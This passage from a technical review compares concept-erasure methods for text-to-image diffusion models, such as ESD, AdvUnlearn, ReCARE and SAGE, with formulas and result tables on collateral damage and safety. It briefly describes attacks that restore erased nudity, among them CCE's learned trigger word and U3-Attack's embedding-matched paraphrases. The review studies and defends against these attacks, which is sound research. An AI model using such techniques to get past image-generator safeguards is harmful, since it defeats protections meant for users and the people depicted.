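Yousaf and colleagues argue that the early collapse still harms the final model, because its effects on the structure of the embedding space remain after the spread has recovered. This is possible, since prompts can spread out again without returning to their old neighbours. But the denoising network receives embeddings only from the finished encoder, so the early collapse matters only through the changes it left in the encoder's weights. A curve of the spread ratio can't show those changes.

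One could test the geometric explanation on copies of the encoder saved at different points in training, all from one method and one dataset. For each copy, one would measure the spread, the overlap and the average cosine of benign prompts with their old embeddings, then run TIFA on the images. If TIFA recovered along with the spread, that would support the explanation. If TIFA kept falling while the spread recovered, contraction would look like a side effect. Longer training may not complete the recovery, since Hu and colleagues found with their own method that excessive fine-tuning of the text encoder makes images deviate substantially from the originals.

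### Is it the vector that the denoising network uses?

All these figures depend on which single vector is used to represent the 77 that the denoising network receives. Neither Yousaf and colleagues nor Ahn and Jung state which one they used. The pooled vector would leave out every word's vector. CLIP also multiplies the pooled vector by another matrix before comparing text with images, and the resulting vector is not an input to the denoising network.

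Joining the 77 rows end to end would include everything, but it would also make all prompts look more alike. No words come before the start marker, so its row is the same for every prompt and adds an identical block of numbers to each vector. In short prompts, most of the rows are padding, which may have little to do with how the model draws three dogs. A fuller analysis would report the spread separately for the rows of nouns, numbers and colours, and for the closing marker.

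The spread ratio also doesn't measure changes in embedding length, which occur in another kind of training. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* studies models that learn a new word for a user's own subject, such as a particular pet. The word's embedding drifts in both direction and length during training, and correcting both afterward makes images follow their prompts better. The paper uses "semantic collapse" to mean this drift of a single learned embedding, not the contraction of many prompts. Its results don't show that safety training also changes embedding length.

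Other researchers can check at least part of this. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) released the text encoder they trained with their own repair. Its weights are on the Hugging Face model page *SAGE* and load directly into Stable Diffusion v1.4, so anyone can extract all 77 rows of its output and compare them with the original encoder's.

### What a developer can use these checks for

The spread ratio and neighbour overlap take far less compute than a TIFA run, because they need only one pass of each prompt through each text encoder. A TIFA run on one model requires 4,081 images. At 50 steps and two noise estimates per step, that is about 408,000 passes through the denoising network, followed by 25,829 questions for the judge. A developer could calculate the spread ratio and neighbour overlap after every few updates and notice a problem during training.

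These measurements are most useful for choosing which outputs to check. For example, a spread ratio of 0.68 for food is a good reason to generate and check a few hundred food pictures, but no one has established a ratio below which pictures get worse. A reassuring result is less reliable than a worrying one, because the measurements don't detect shared rotations, changes of length or damage in the denoising network.

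For counts and colours, a developer could test the proposed mechanism much more directly with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "two giraffes" and "three giraffes", or "a red vase" and "a blue vase", than with an average over thousands of unrelated captions. The developer would compare each pair's distance before and after training, in the rows that the denoising network receives, and then check whether the pairs that moved closest together are the ones the model now confuses.

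## Damage that arises outside the text encoder: concepts that share features with the target

MACE and STEREO damage benign images without changing the text encoder, so some of the damage must come from changes to the denoising network. One likely reason is that harmful concepts share features with harmless ones. A picture of a naked person also contains a face, limbs and usually a room or a landscape, so training a model not to draw naked people may make it worse at drawing people in general.

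### How ESD erases a concept

Many erasure methods build on ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs the name of a concept but no pictures of it, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training signal. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes a training step that works as follows:

1. The model in training produces a partly denoised image $x_t$.
2. The frozen model estimates the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the concept's name $c$ as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
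3. The difference between the two estimates shows what the concept contributes. The software sets a target on the opposite side of the empty-prompt estimate.
4. The optimiser adjusts the trainable model so that its own estimate for $c$ moves toward that target.

With $\epsilon_0$ for the frozen model and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the trainable one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\bigl[\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_0(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\rVert^2$$

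The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If one entry of the noise estimate is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity", then $\eta=1$ gives a target of −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as the original estimate was above it. The target is calculated using the guidance formula with a negative scale.

The difference in the third step probably contains more than nudity. The word "nudity" makes the original model draw people, which an empty prompt does much less often, so ESD may train the model away from features of people in general. This is an inference from the formula, but Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, make a similar point about training on images. A model that unlearns a picture of a naked woman in a forest could also lose the ability to draw women and forests.

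ESD's loss contains no benign prompts, so it does not penalise such side effects. *CRCE* (2025) criticises the method for ignoring concepts related to the target. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD also disturbs the spatial and semantic consistency of unrelated concepts.

The damage depends on which weights ESD changes. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. ESD-u trains the other layers, and *FlowErase-RL* lists it as the variant for nudity. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) warns that ESD-u can significantly degrade the remaining concepts, although it describes ESD-u as training all the weights. Developers who remove nudity may therefore be using the variant that does more damage. The ESD objective is still in use, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models, which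 are newer image generators that predict a velocity instead of noise.

### Retain losses protect the prompts on their list

The usual remedy is to add a retain loss, which penalises changes in the model's output for a list of benign prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use one in AdvUnlearn:

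$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{p\in P}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid p)-\epsilon_0(x_t\mid p)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ is the list of benign prompts, which many papers call anchors. (Others, such as Kumari (2023) in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, use "anchor" for the concept that replaces the target.) Like DES's benign loss, this is a point-wise constraint, but it applies to the denoising network's output instead of the embedding.

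Zhang and colleagues needed this loss because they combined ESD with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them. The table gives their results for nudity, with attack success rates measured using UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises the wording of a prompt.

| Method | Part trained | Retain loss | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
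| Original | None | No | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | No | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoising network | No | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | Yes | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.13 | 19.34 |

When AdvUnlearn trained the denoising network, the retain loss repaired most of the damage to FID but removed almost three-quarters of the safety gain from adversarial training. The trade-off was better in the text encoder, which is why AdvUnlearn normally trains that part.

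AdvUnlearn's list has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]", with classes from datasets such as ImageNet and COCO. Each training step uses five of them, so over 1,000 steps the model sees each prompt about 20 times. The prompts are worded almost the same as GenEval's, which may explain why AdvUnlearn loses much less on GenEval than on T2I-CompBench++.

The list also lacks prompts close to the target. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove prompts related to the erased concept, so that the retain loss would not work against the erasure. When the target is nudity, this filter may well remove prompts about people, leaving the prompts most at risk unprotected.

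### When "a person" no longer yields a person

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that after AdvUnlearn, STEREO or AGE (a method that selects its anchors adaptively) had erased nudity, the model often failed to draw a person for the prompt "A person". Removing Van Gogh's style similarly damaged the model's ability to draw stars, and removing the tench, a fish, damaged its ability to draw fresh water. Kim and colleagues call these harmless concepts that appear with the target "co-occurring associated retained concepts".

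To measure the loss, they generate images from prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". CLIP then compares each image with the word "person" and with 80 object words from COCO. The score is the share of images for which "person" ranks first:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{"person" has the highest CLIP similarity to image } s\bigr]$$

A random ranking would score about 0.01. The test is easy to pass, since a badly drawn figure in the wrong setting still counts if it looks more like a person than like an unrelated object such as a toaster.

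Across targets and methods, the score correlates at 0.905 with the number of images in which human evaluators saw the concept. STEREO is the exception for "person", with a score below the human count. Its images contain figures, but they are degraded and hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is stricter than a human count. STEREO's 0.11 in the table below therefore does not show that people are missing from 89 percent of its images.

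| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing tench | Success of CCE attack for nudity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 57 |
| SPM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 38 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | not reported | 62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 53 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | not reported | 45 |
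| RECE | 0.83 | 0.83 | not reported | 40 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 27 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 65 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 20 |

ReCARE is Kim and colleagues' own method. The CCE attack learns a new artificial word that makes the model generate the erased concept again, so it needs access to the model itself.

Most methods preserve "person" fairly well, but AdvUnlearn and STEREO damage it severely. A good result for one target does not carry over to another. MACE keeps "person" at 0.95 but loses "stars" almost completely. A high score for "person" is also weak evidence that the rest of the picture is preserved, because MACE lost more than a third of its score on the neutral rewrites that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested.

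Kim and colleagues suggest that the damage spreads because CLIP gives co-occurring concepts overlapping embeddings, but they do not measure the overlap. If they are right, the text encoder could contribute to the damage even when a method leaves it unchanged, because the altered denoising network would receive similar inputs for "nudity" and "person".

Scores for other words suggest that AdvUnlearn and STEREO fail in different ways. AdvUnlearn scores 0.86 for "woman" and 0.87 for "lady", but 0.20 for "human" and 0.04 for "mistress". It can evidently still draw people, so the problem seems to be how it handles particular words. That would fit a method that retrains the text encoder. STEREO scores below 0.6 for all ten words in the test, which looks more like general damage to its ability to draw people.

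The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP, another model that compares images with text, and state that the methods rank in the same order, but this doesn't match their published numbers. AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.26. The correlation rises to about 0.6 without AdvUnlearn, whose value may be a misprint. AGE's score for "person" also appears as 0.79 in one table and 0.56 in another. The human counts are therefore better evidence that the damage is real.

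### How the choice of anchors changes the result

Kim and colleagues also tested the role of anchors directly. They trained STEREO to remove nudity with five sets of anchors, then used an object detector to look for people in images generated from the prompt "A person".

| Anchors | Share of images with a detected person |
|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.44 |
| "Person" | 0.64 |
| GPT-5's list of harmless things that occur with nudity | 0.68 |
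| A dictionary's list of common words | 0.71 |
| "Figure" | 0.92 |

The anchors alone more than doubled the detection rate, which is good evidence that some collateral damage comes from gaps in the list. A relational loss on the same list would not fill those gaps. Such gaps arise easily. GPT-5's suggestions included beaches, saunas, bracelets and yoga, which often appear with naked people in pictures, but using them as anchors does not protect the people themselves.

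The anchor "person" did worse than "figure", which is strange because "person" matches the test prompt almost exactly. Kim and colleagues conclude that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Chance in training could also explain part of the gap, and repeated runs with each anchor would show how much.

### How ReCARE selects words to protect

ReCARE derives its anchors from images of the target. For nudity, the original model generates 500 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person". CLIP finds the 50 words in its vocabulary that best match each image, and ReCARE keeps the 100 words that appear most often among these matches.

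This list contains harmful words such as "naked" and irrelevant ones such as "scarlett". To separate them, ReCARE measures how much of each word's embedding $e_t$ lies outside the direction of the target's embedding $e_c$:

$$r(e_t)=\lVert e_t-(e_t\cdot e_c)\,e_c\rVert$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the sine of the angle between them. A word with a cosine of 0.9 to the target scores 0.44, and a word with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.87. ReCARE sorts the words into six clusters and discards the cluster with the lowest average score, which is too close to nudity, and the one with the highest, which is too weakly related to it.

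ReCARE then filters individual words within the remaining clusters. It leaves out one word at a time and recalculates the cluster's centre. If the centre moves unusually far from the target's direction, the missing word was pulling the cluster toward nudity, and ReCARE discards that word. This step is meant to catch words such as "stripped" and "body". Between 40 and 70 words usually remain, including "person", "woman", "figure" and "mannequin". The whole selection takes less than two minutes.

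Training uses the protected words in both the retain loss and the erase loss. The retain loss keeps the model's noise estimates for prompts such as "a photo of a person" close to the original model's. The erase loss takes the original model's estimate for the protected words, subtracts a direction that represents nudity, and trains the model to output the result when the prompt contains harmful words. A request for nudity should then steer the image toward an ordinary person instead of a random scene.

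ReCARE scores 0.94 for "person" and lets through 11 percent of CCE attacks, which is better than STEREO on both counts. A method can therefore resist this attack without severely damaging "person". ReCARE also keeps the usual point-wise retain loss, so its result suggests that point-wise matching can work well when the list covers the right words. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the list, because ReCARE also uses a different erase loss.

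ReCARE's advantage may also be smaller on words outside its training lists. Those lists include "person", "stars" and "freshwater", as well as all ten words in the wider test, where ReCARE averages 0.95. Testing words such as "nurse" or "dancer", if training left them out, would show whether the protection extends to new words. Kim and colleagues checked general quality only with FID and CLIPScore, so it is unknown whether ReCARE keeps counts and colours correct.

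Small differences in the score mean little. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 1 to 1.5, the score for "person" fell from 0.94 to 0.82, although the extra weight should have protected the word better. The filters matter more for safety than for preserving people. Without them, the score was still 0.88, but the attack's success rate rose from 11 to 27 percent. Kim and colleagues' combined ranking is unreliable because several entries do not match the formula they give. SPM should get 0.67 instead of 0.30, though ReCARE would still lead with 0.76.

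Other methods avoid word lists. Park, Yun and colleagues use pairs of images to show the model what to keep. They add noise to an unsafe image and let the model restore it with guidance away from "naked" and, where possible, toward "dressed". The resulting safe image has the same person and background as the original, and they train the model to prefer it. *AEGIS* (2026) also uses no retain set and restricts the training gradients instead. It attributes the usual trade-off to the large weight changes that robust erasure requires.

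### Removing only the part that is not shared

Covariance-aware erasure deals with shared features by changing what it removes. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) developed it in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* from AdaVD, a method introduced in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024). During generation, both methods edit the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry what each token contributes to the picture. Neither method changes the model's weights.

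AdaVD records the value vector $t$ that the target produces. It then removes the part of each token's value $v$ that lies along $t$:

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{t\cdot v}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

The gate $\delta$ depends on the cosine between $t$ and $v$ and is close to zero for tokens unlike the target, so most unrelated prompts pass through almost unchanged. The weakness is that $t$ also contains features of other concepts. The vector for Snoopy, for example, presumably includes the outlines and flat colours of cartoons in general.

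Upman and colleagues record the values $b_1,\dots,b_M$ of a few concepts to be kept, normally six. They use these to calculate a new direction $d$, which replaces $t$ everywhere except in the gate:

$$d=\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_m b_m^{\top}+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The sum shows which directions the kept concepts use most. Multiplying $t$ by the inverse shrinks it in those directions, so the edit removes less of what the target shares with the kept concepts. The shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ controls how strong this protection is. As $\gamma$ becomes very large, $d$ points in the same direction as $t$, and the method becomes AdaVD.

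A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the target be $t=(1,1)$, and let the kept concepts use only the first axis, so that the sum is the diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(1,0)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the matrix to invert is $\text{diag}(1.5,0.5)$, which gives $d=(0.67,2)$. With the gate fully open ($\delta=1$), the two methods change a kept vector and the target as follows:

| Vector before the edit | After AdaVD | After covariance-aware erasure |
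|---|---|---|
| Kept concept, (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.3) |
| Target, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |

AdaVD turns the kept vector by 45 degrees. The new direction turns it by only 18 degrees but leaves more of the target in place. The remainder lies mostly on the shared axis, so it should do little harm if that axis carries only harmless features.

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the edit stops changing any combination of the kept concepts' values, including combinations that no one listed. The similarities between those vectors therefore stay the same, which a point-wise loss does not guarantee. But this protection covers at most six directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the proof covers only one edit in one layer. The paper on AdaVD leaves the cumulative effect of edits across layers to future work.

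Upman and colleagues tested the method on cartoon characters, art styles and celebrities. The table shows the results of erasing Snoopy. A lower CLIPScore for Snoopy means stronger erasure, and a lower FID for the other concepts means their images changed less. The original model's CLIPScore for Snoopy is 28.51.

| Method | CLIPScore, Snoopy | FID, Mickey | FID, Spongebob | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
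| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 111.90 | 43.27 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 2.32 |
| Covariance-aware erasure | 19.42 | 4.43 | 7.42 | 1.95 |

AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over MACE. Upman and colleagues also copied the results for both older methods from the AdaVD evaluation instead of rerunning them, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the further improvement over AdaVD. The gains were larger for some celebrities. When they erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise fell from 13.11 with AdaVD to 5.89 with their method.

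When Snoopy and Mickey were both targets, the method erased Mickey less completely than AdaVD did. Mickey's CLIPScore fell from 26.57 to 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD. Upman and colleagues present this as intended, because they favor preservation over erasure. That may be acceptable for a copyrighted character, but weaker erasure would be harder to defend in a safety method.

Their detailed results suggest more serious damage. When they erased only Snoopy, the CLIPScore for Mickey fell from 26.50 to 23.92 and the score for Spongebob from 27.30 to 22.74, while AdaVD left both almost unchanged. Mickey's score fell by 2.6 points when Mickey was meant to be kept, compared with only about 4 when Mickey was a target. The paper treats these scores as secondary and does not explain them. They could be an error, because Spongebob scores a normal 27.24 when both Snoopy and Mickey are targets.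 If they are correct, FID again fails to reflect damage to the concepts that the method should protect.

The choice of kept concepts, or anchors, also affects erasure here. When the target was Bruce Lee, closely related anchors gave the weakest erasure, with a CLIPScore of 22.88, compared with 17.19 for a set chosen to be separate from him. Upman and colleagues explain that anchors too close to the target protect the target itself. ReCARE discards the words nearest to nudity for a similar reason. Useful anchors apparently have to share features with the target without containing it, and it is not obvious whether words such as "body" meet that condition.

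Upman and colleagues did not test nudity or adversarial prompts, so the method's value for safety is unknown. Anyone who runs the model can also switch the edit off, as with SLD.

### Erasing a combination instead of its parts

Some harmful images consist entirely of harmless parts. A child and a glass of wine are both acceptable subjects, but a child drinking wine may not be. Erasing "child" or "wine" would damage many benign outputs, so *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes erasing only the combination.

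A child drinking wine can be represented as a small graph with objects as nodes and actions as edges. The target is the edge "drinking" between "child" and "wine". The graph also includes what should be kept, which is each object by itself, the same action with other objects, and the same two objects in a safe relation, such as a child standing beside a bottle.

Training adds small adapter layers to the model and uses six loss terms. Two push text embeddings away from image embeddings for the unsafe combination and its paraphrases. Three keep matching texts and images together for the safe objects, the safe relations and unrelated concepts. The last keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.

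Anilkumar and colleagues tested this on CLIP with a harmless substitute, a child eating a hamburger. They chose a relation that CLIP clearly encoded, so that any loss would come from their method. The cosine similarity between text and image fell from 0.30 to −0.39 for paraphrased captions and from 0.27 to −0.43 for images in an unfamiliar style. For safe cases, such as people drinking coffee or the Eiffel Tower, it changed by 0.01 to 0.06.

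The separation is clear, but the side effects are not negligible. The largest, a change of 0.06, is about a fifth of the original cosine of 0.28. The strongly negative values also suggest that CLIP has learned to reject the combination rather than forget it, since the embeddings of an unrelated caption and image would not be expected to point in opposite directions.

The experiment covers one relation, uses synthetic images and includes no image generator. It compares the full method only with reduced versions of itself, such as one that keeps just the main push term. The hardest cases are those closest to the target, such as a child holding a wine glass without drinking, and Anilkumar and colleagues leave a benchmark for them to future work. They say two earlier methods, concept-combination erasure and FADE, have similar aims for image generators. They plan to use their own method next to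 edit the denoising network or its cross-attention layers. A test there could show whether the model still draws the child and the wine correctly when they appear separately.

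## Adding constraints on spread and neighbourhoods

Yousaf and colleagues propose a repair for damage inside the text encoder, which they call SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization). It keeps the losses of DES, including the point-wise loss for benign prompts, and adds two terms. One protects the spread of the benign embeddings, and the other protects the similarities between neighbouring prompts:

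$$L=L_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_u L_{\text{util}}+\lambda_s L_{\text{spread}}+\lambda_l L_{\text{neigh}}$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ combines DES's losses for unsafe prompts and for the word "nudity", and $L_{\text{util}}$ is DES's benign loss. The paper doesn't give the values of the three weights. As in DES, only the text encoder changes.

### The spread term

For each batch of benign prompts, SAGE calculates the spread under the original encoder, $S_0$, and under the encoder in training, $S_\theta$. It penalises only a shortfall:

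$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta)$$

When the spread in the earlier example contracts from 0.5 to 0.4, the point-wise loss is only 0.005, but the spread term is 0.1. The spread term also rises sooner, so it penalises the first small movement that point-wise training can leave uncorrected. If every embedding in that example turns one degree toward the common direction, the point-wise loss is 0.00015 and the spread term is 0.017, over a hundred times as much.

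However, the term constrains only the average. Food prompts could stay crowded together if other prompts moved far enough apart to make up for it.

Yousaf and colleagues compared this term with a symmetric penalty, $(S_\theta-S_0)^2$, which also discourages expansion. The symmetric version had a higher attack success rate (2.4 percent against 1.1) and a lower CLIPScore (25.9 against 26.4). They conclude that the encoder needs freedom to expand. But squaring also weakens the penalty, since a shortfall of 0.1 is penalised by only 0.01, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing expansion.

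### The neighbour term

The neighbour term compares cosine similarities before and after training. For each benign prompt, SAGE finds the 15 prompts that were most similar to it under the original encoder. It collects all these pairs in a set $\mathcal K$ and standardises both sets of similarities, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With hats for the standardised values, the loss is

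$$L_{\text{neigh}}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}\hat c_\theta(i,j)\,\hat c_0(i,j)$$

The average product of two standardised lists is their Pearson correlation, so the loss equals 1 minus that correlation. The loss is 0 when the new similarities are an increasing linear function of the old ones.

The correlation loss does not penalise an even contraction. If every gap between a cosine and 1 shrinks by a fifth, similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.92, 0.84 and 0.68. The new values are a linear function of the old ones, so the correlation is 1 and the loss is 0. SAGE therefore needs the spread term too. It still needs the point-wise loss, because neither new term penalises a rotation shared by all embeddings.

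Three features of the formula make the neighbour term looser than its name suggests. These are inferences from the formula, not results in the paper.

The correlation is computed over all pairs together, rather than separately for each prompt. Suppose one prompt has two neighbours with similarities of 0.90 and 0.88, and a more isolated prompt has two with similarities of 0.50 and 0.48. If each prompt's two neighbours swap similarities, the correlation between the old and new values is still 0.995, because the difference between the prompts is much larger than the differences within each prompt's list.

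The set $\mathcal K$ also contains only pairs that were originally close. If "cat" drifts next to "three golden retrievers", the term does not penalise their new closeness. It can act only indirectly, through the similarities between "cat" and its former neighbours.

As the formula is written, SAGE's neighbours come from within a batch of 128 prompts. With random batches, the fifteenth-nearest prompt in a batch is typically about the 800th-nearest in the full training set of 6,911. Two prompts that differ only in a number would share a batch in about 2 percent of epochs, and training lasts two epochs. The term therefore mostly preserves fairly broad similarities.

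### Why SAGE adds "nudity" before comparing neighbours

Restoring the original neighbourhoods could also restore harmful associations, because even benign prompts have some similarity to "nudity" under the original encoder. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the original embedding of "nudity" to each new benign embedding before they calculate its similarities:

$$\tilde z_i=T_\theta(p_i)+\alpha\,T_0(\text{“nudity”}),\qquad \alpha=1$$

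They compare the results with the unmodified original similarities. An encoder that subtracted "nudity" from every benign prompt would match the original similarities perfectly, so the term encourages embeddings that work once the harmful direction is gone. DES uses the same technique in the second half of its benign loss.

A small calculation shows what the change can and cannot do. Take embeddings of length 1 and suppose that two prompts have a cosine of $c$ with each other and the same cosine $a$ with "nudity". After the addition, their similarity is

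$$1-\frac{1-c}{2+2a}$$

If every benign prompt had the same $a$, the new similarity would be a linear function of $c$, and standardising would cancel the addition. The added vector therefore matters only when some prompts are closer to "nudity" than others. For example, two prompts with $c=0.5$ get a new similarity of 0.75 if $a=0$ but 0.83 if $a=0.5$. The encoder can reduce the loss by evening out these differences, which may leave less for an attack to exploit.

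Removing the added vector raised the average attack success rate from 1.1 to 4.3 percent and barely changed CLIPScore (from 26.4 to 26.5). Most of the increase in attack success came from Ring-A-Bell, where 15 of the 107 attacks succeeded instead of 3.

### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

SAGE repairs most of the damage that DES does to images, with almost no loss of safety. The last column shows how much of that damage it repairs.

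| Measure | Original | DES | SAGE | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 76.3 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 81% |
| GenEval, four categories | 60.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 | 76% |
| DPG-Bench | 56.1 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 73% |
| CLIPScore | 26.5 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 90% |
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 23% |
| Rank correlation of distances | 1 | 0.343 | 0.649 | 47% |
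| Attack success rate (%) | 67.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |

The abstract reports a TIFA gain of 5.0 percent "over prior state-of-the-art". The gain over DES is 3.8 points, which is 5.0 percent of the original model's score. RECE already scored 74.8 on TIFA, only 0.6 points below SAGE, but 18.1 percent of attacks on it succeed.

SAGE's remaining loss is larger on the long prompts of DPG-Bench, at 5.5 percent of the original score, against 1.2 percent on TIFA.

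SAGE raises the TIFA food score from 71.1 to 83.5, close to the original model's 84.1. Counting recovers least, with SAGE regaining only 1.8 of the 4.3 points that DES lost on TIFA's counting questions. On GenEval's counting prompts, SAGE gets about 110 of 320 images right, compared with 100 for DES and 118 for the original. It also recovers about half of the numeracy loss on T2I-CompBench++. Each of these counting differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent across the three benchmarks, so SAGE may be least effective at repairing errors like the miscounted vases described earlier. The reason may be that the training prompts rarely specify numbers.

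The spread ratio of 0.96 shows that the spread term works, since SAGE trains on that quantity directly. Neighbour overlap is more informative. It recovers by less than a quarter, and a prompt still loses an average of 23 to 37 percent of its five nearest neighbours, yet the TIFA score is nearly back to normal. Many neighbour changes must therefore be harmless, at least to the details TIFA checks.

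Yousaf and colleagues also tried the U3-Attack, which searches for paraphrases whose embeddings match that of an unsafe phrase. According to Stable Diffusion's safety checker, it succeeded on 1.3 percent of attempts against SAGE, 6.8 percent against AdvUnlearn and 84.5 percent against the original model. They did not run it on DES, so these results do not show whether the new terms affect resistance to this attack.

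### What the ablation shows about the cause

Correlations between geometry and image quality cannot separate a cause from a side effect. An ablation comes closer, because it adds the terms one at a time and observes what happens to the pictures:

| Added to DES | Attack success rate (%) | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 |
| Spread term | 1.1 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 74.5 |
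| Neighbour term | 1.7 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 76.0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 75.4 |

Each term improves TIFA by several points, which is more than chance in the choice of test prompts should produce, and neither term uses images or TIFA's questions. This is the best evidence that the relations between prompts matter.

The table gives weaker support for the full method. The neighbour term alone gives the highest TIFA score, within 0.3 points of the original model. Adding the spread term lowers TIFA by 0.6 points and the attack success rate by 0.5. The TIFA difference may be noise, but the spread term adds no measurable utility here. Yousaf and colleagues base their claim that the full model has the highest utility on CLIPScore, the metric they criticise elsewhere.

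The ablation also leaves the role of contraction unclear, because the paper reports the spread ratio only for the version with both terms. An encoder trained with only the neighbour term could contract evenly without penalty. If it did and still scored 76.0, contraction would be largely harmless. If its spread stayed near the original, the neighbour term must have prevented contraction indirectly. Yousaf and colleagues say their code is available, so other researchers could train the missing versions and measure them.

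A simpler explanation is that both terms add loss on benign prompts, which reduces the relative weight of the unsafe loss. A larger weight on the point-wise loss might have the same effect, but the paper reports no test of different values for $\lambda_u$.

The closest comparison favours SAGE. Ahn and Jung doubled the weight of DES's benign loss on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and got a CLIPScore of 26.41, but an attack success rate of 9.70 percent. On the same model, SAGE has a CLIPScore of 26.29 and an attack success rate of 0.87 percent. Doubling the weight is evidently a poor substitute for SAGE, but a smaller increase might do better, as might a different point-wise loss, such as the Euclidean distance in SafeText. Nobody has compared these alternatives with SAGE on TIFA at an equal level of safety.

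Another doubt concerns the first row of the ablation, because its figures are identical to those for DES in the main comparison, where Yousaf and colleagues say they used public checkpoints to reproduce earlier methods. If the row comes from a downloaded model, that model may differ from those in the other rows in more than the missing terms. They trained DES at least once, since they plot its spread during training, but they do not say whether this row comes from their own trained model or a public checkpoint.

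### The number of neighbours changes safety unpredictably

Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours after testing seven values with the full method:

| Neighbours per prompt | Average attack success rate (%) | Successful Ring-A-Bell attacks, of 107 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 17 | 26.5 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 8 | 26.5 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 12 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 3 | 26.3 |
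| 75 | 4.1 | 15 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 8 | 26.5 |

The rate triples between 15 and 20 neighbours, falls at 50 and rises again at 75. The paper attributes this to small neighbourhoods capturing too little structure and very large ones including loosely related prompts. But those effects would produce a single best range, with results getting steadily worse on either side. Chance in training is a more likely explanation, since every row seems to come from one trained model. The tests also use at most 250 prompts from each set.

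Removing the "nudity" vector from the neighbour term raised the attack success rate to 4.3 percent, but changing the number of neighbours to 75 raised it to 4.1 percent with the vector still in place. Each change led to 15 successful Ring-A-Bell attacks. These similar results weaken the evidence for adding the vector. Several training runs of each version would show whether it makes a real difference.

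The headline safety figure may also be optimistic, because Yousaf and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest attack success rate on prompts from the same test sets they used for the final results. The other six settings average 3.0 percent. A model with that rate would still be far safer than the original, but it would no longer match DES.

These tests give limited evidence about utility, because the comparisons of neighbour counts, of the added vector and of the symmetric penalty all use only CLIPScore to measure benign performance. CLIPScore is no worse with 100 neighbours, where the term covers most of the pairs in a batch, than with 15. So there is no evidence yet that preserving *local* structure is better for benign prompts than preserving similarities in general.

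### Other models and other harms

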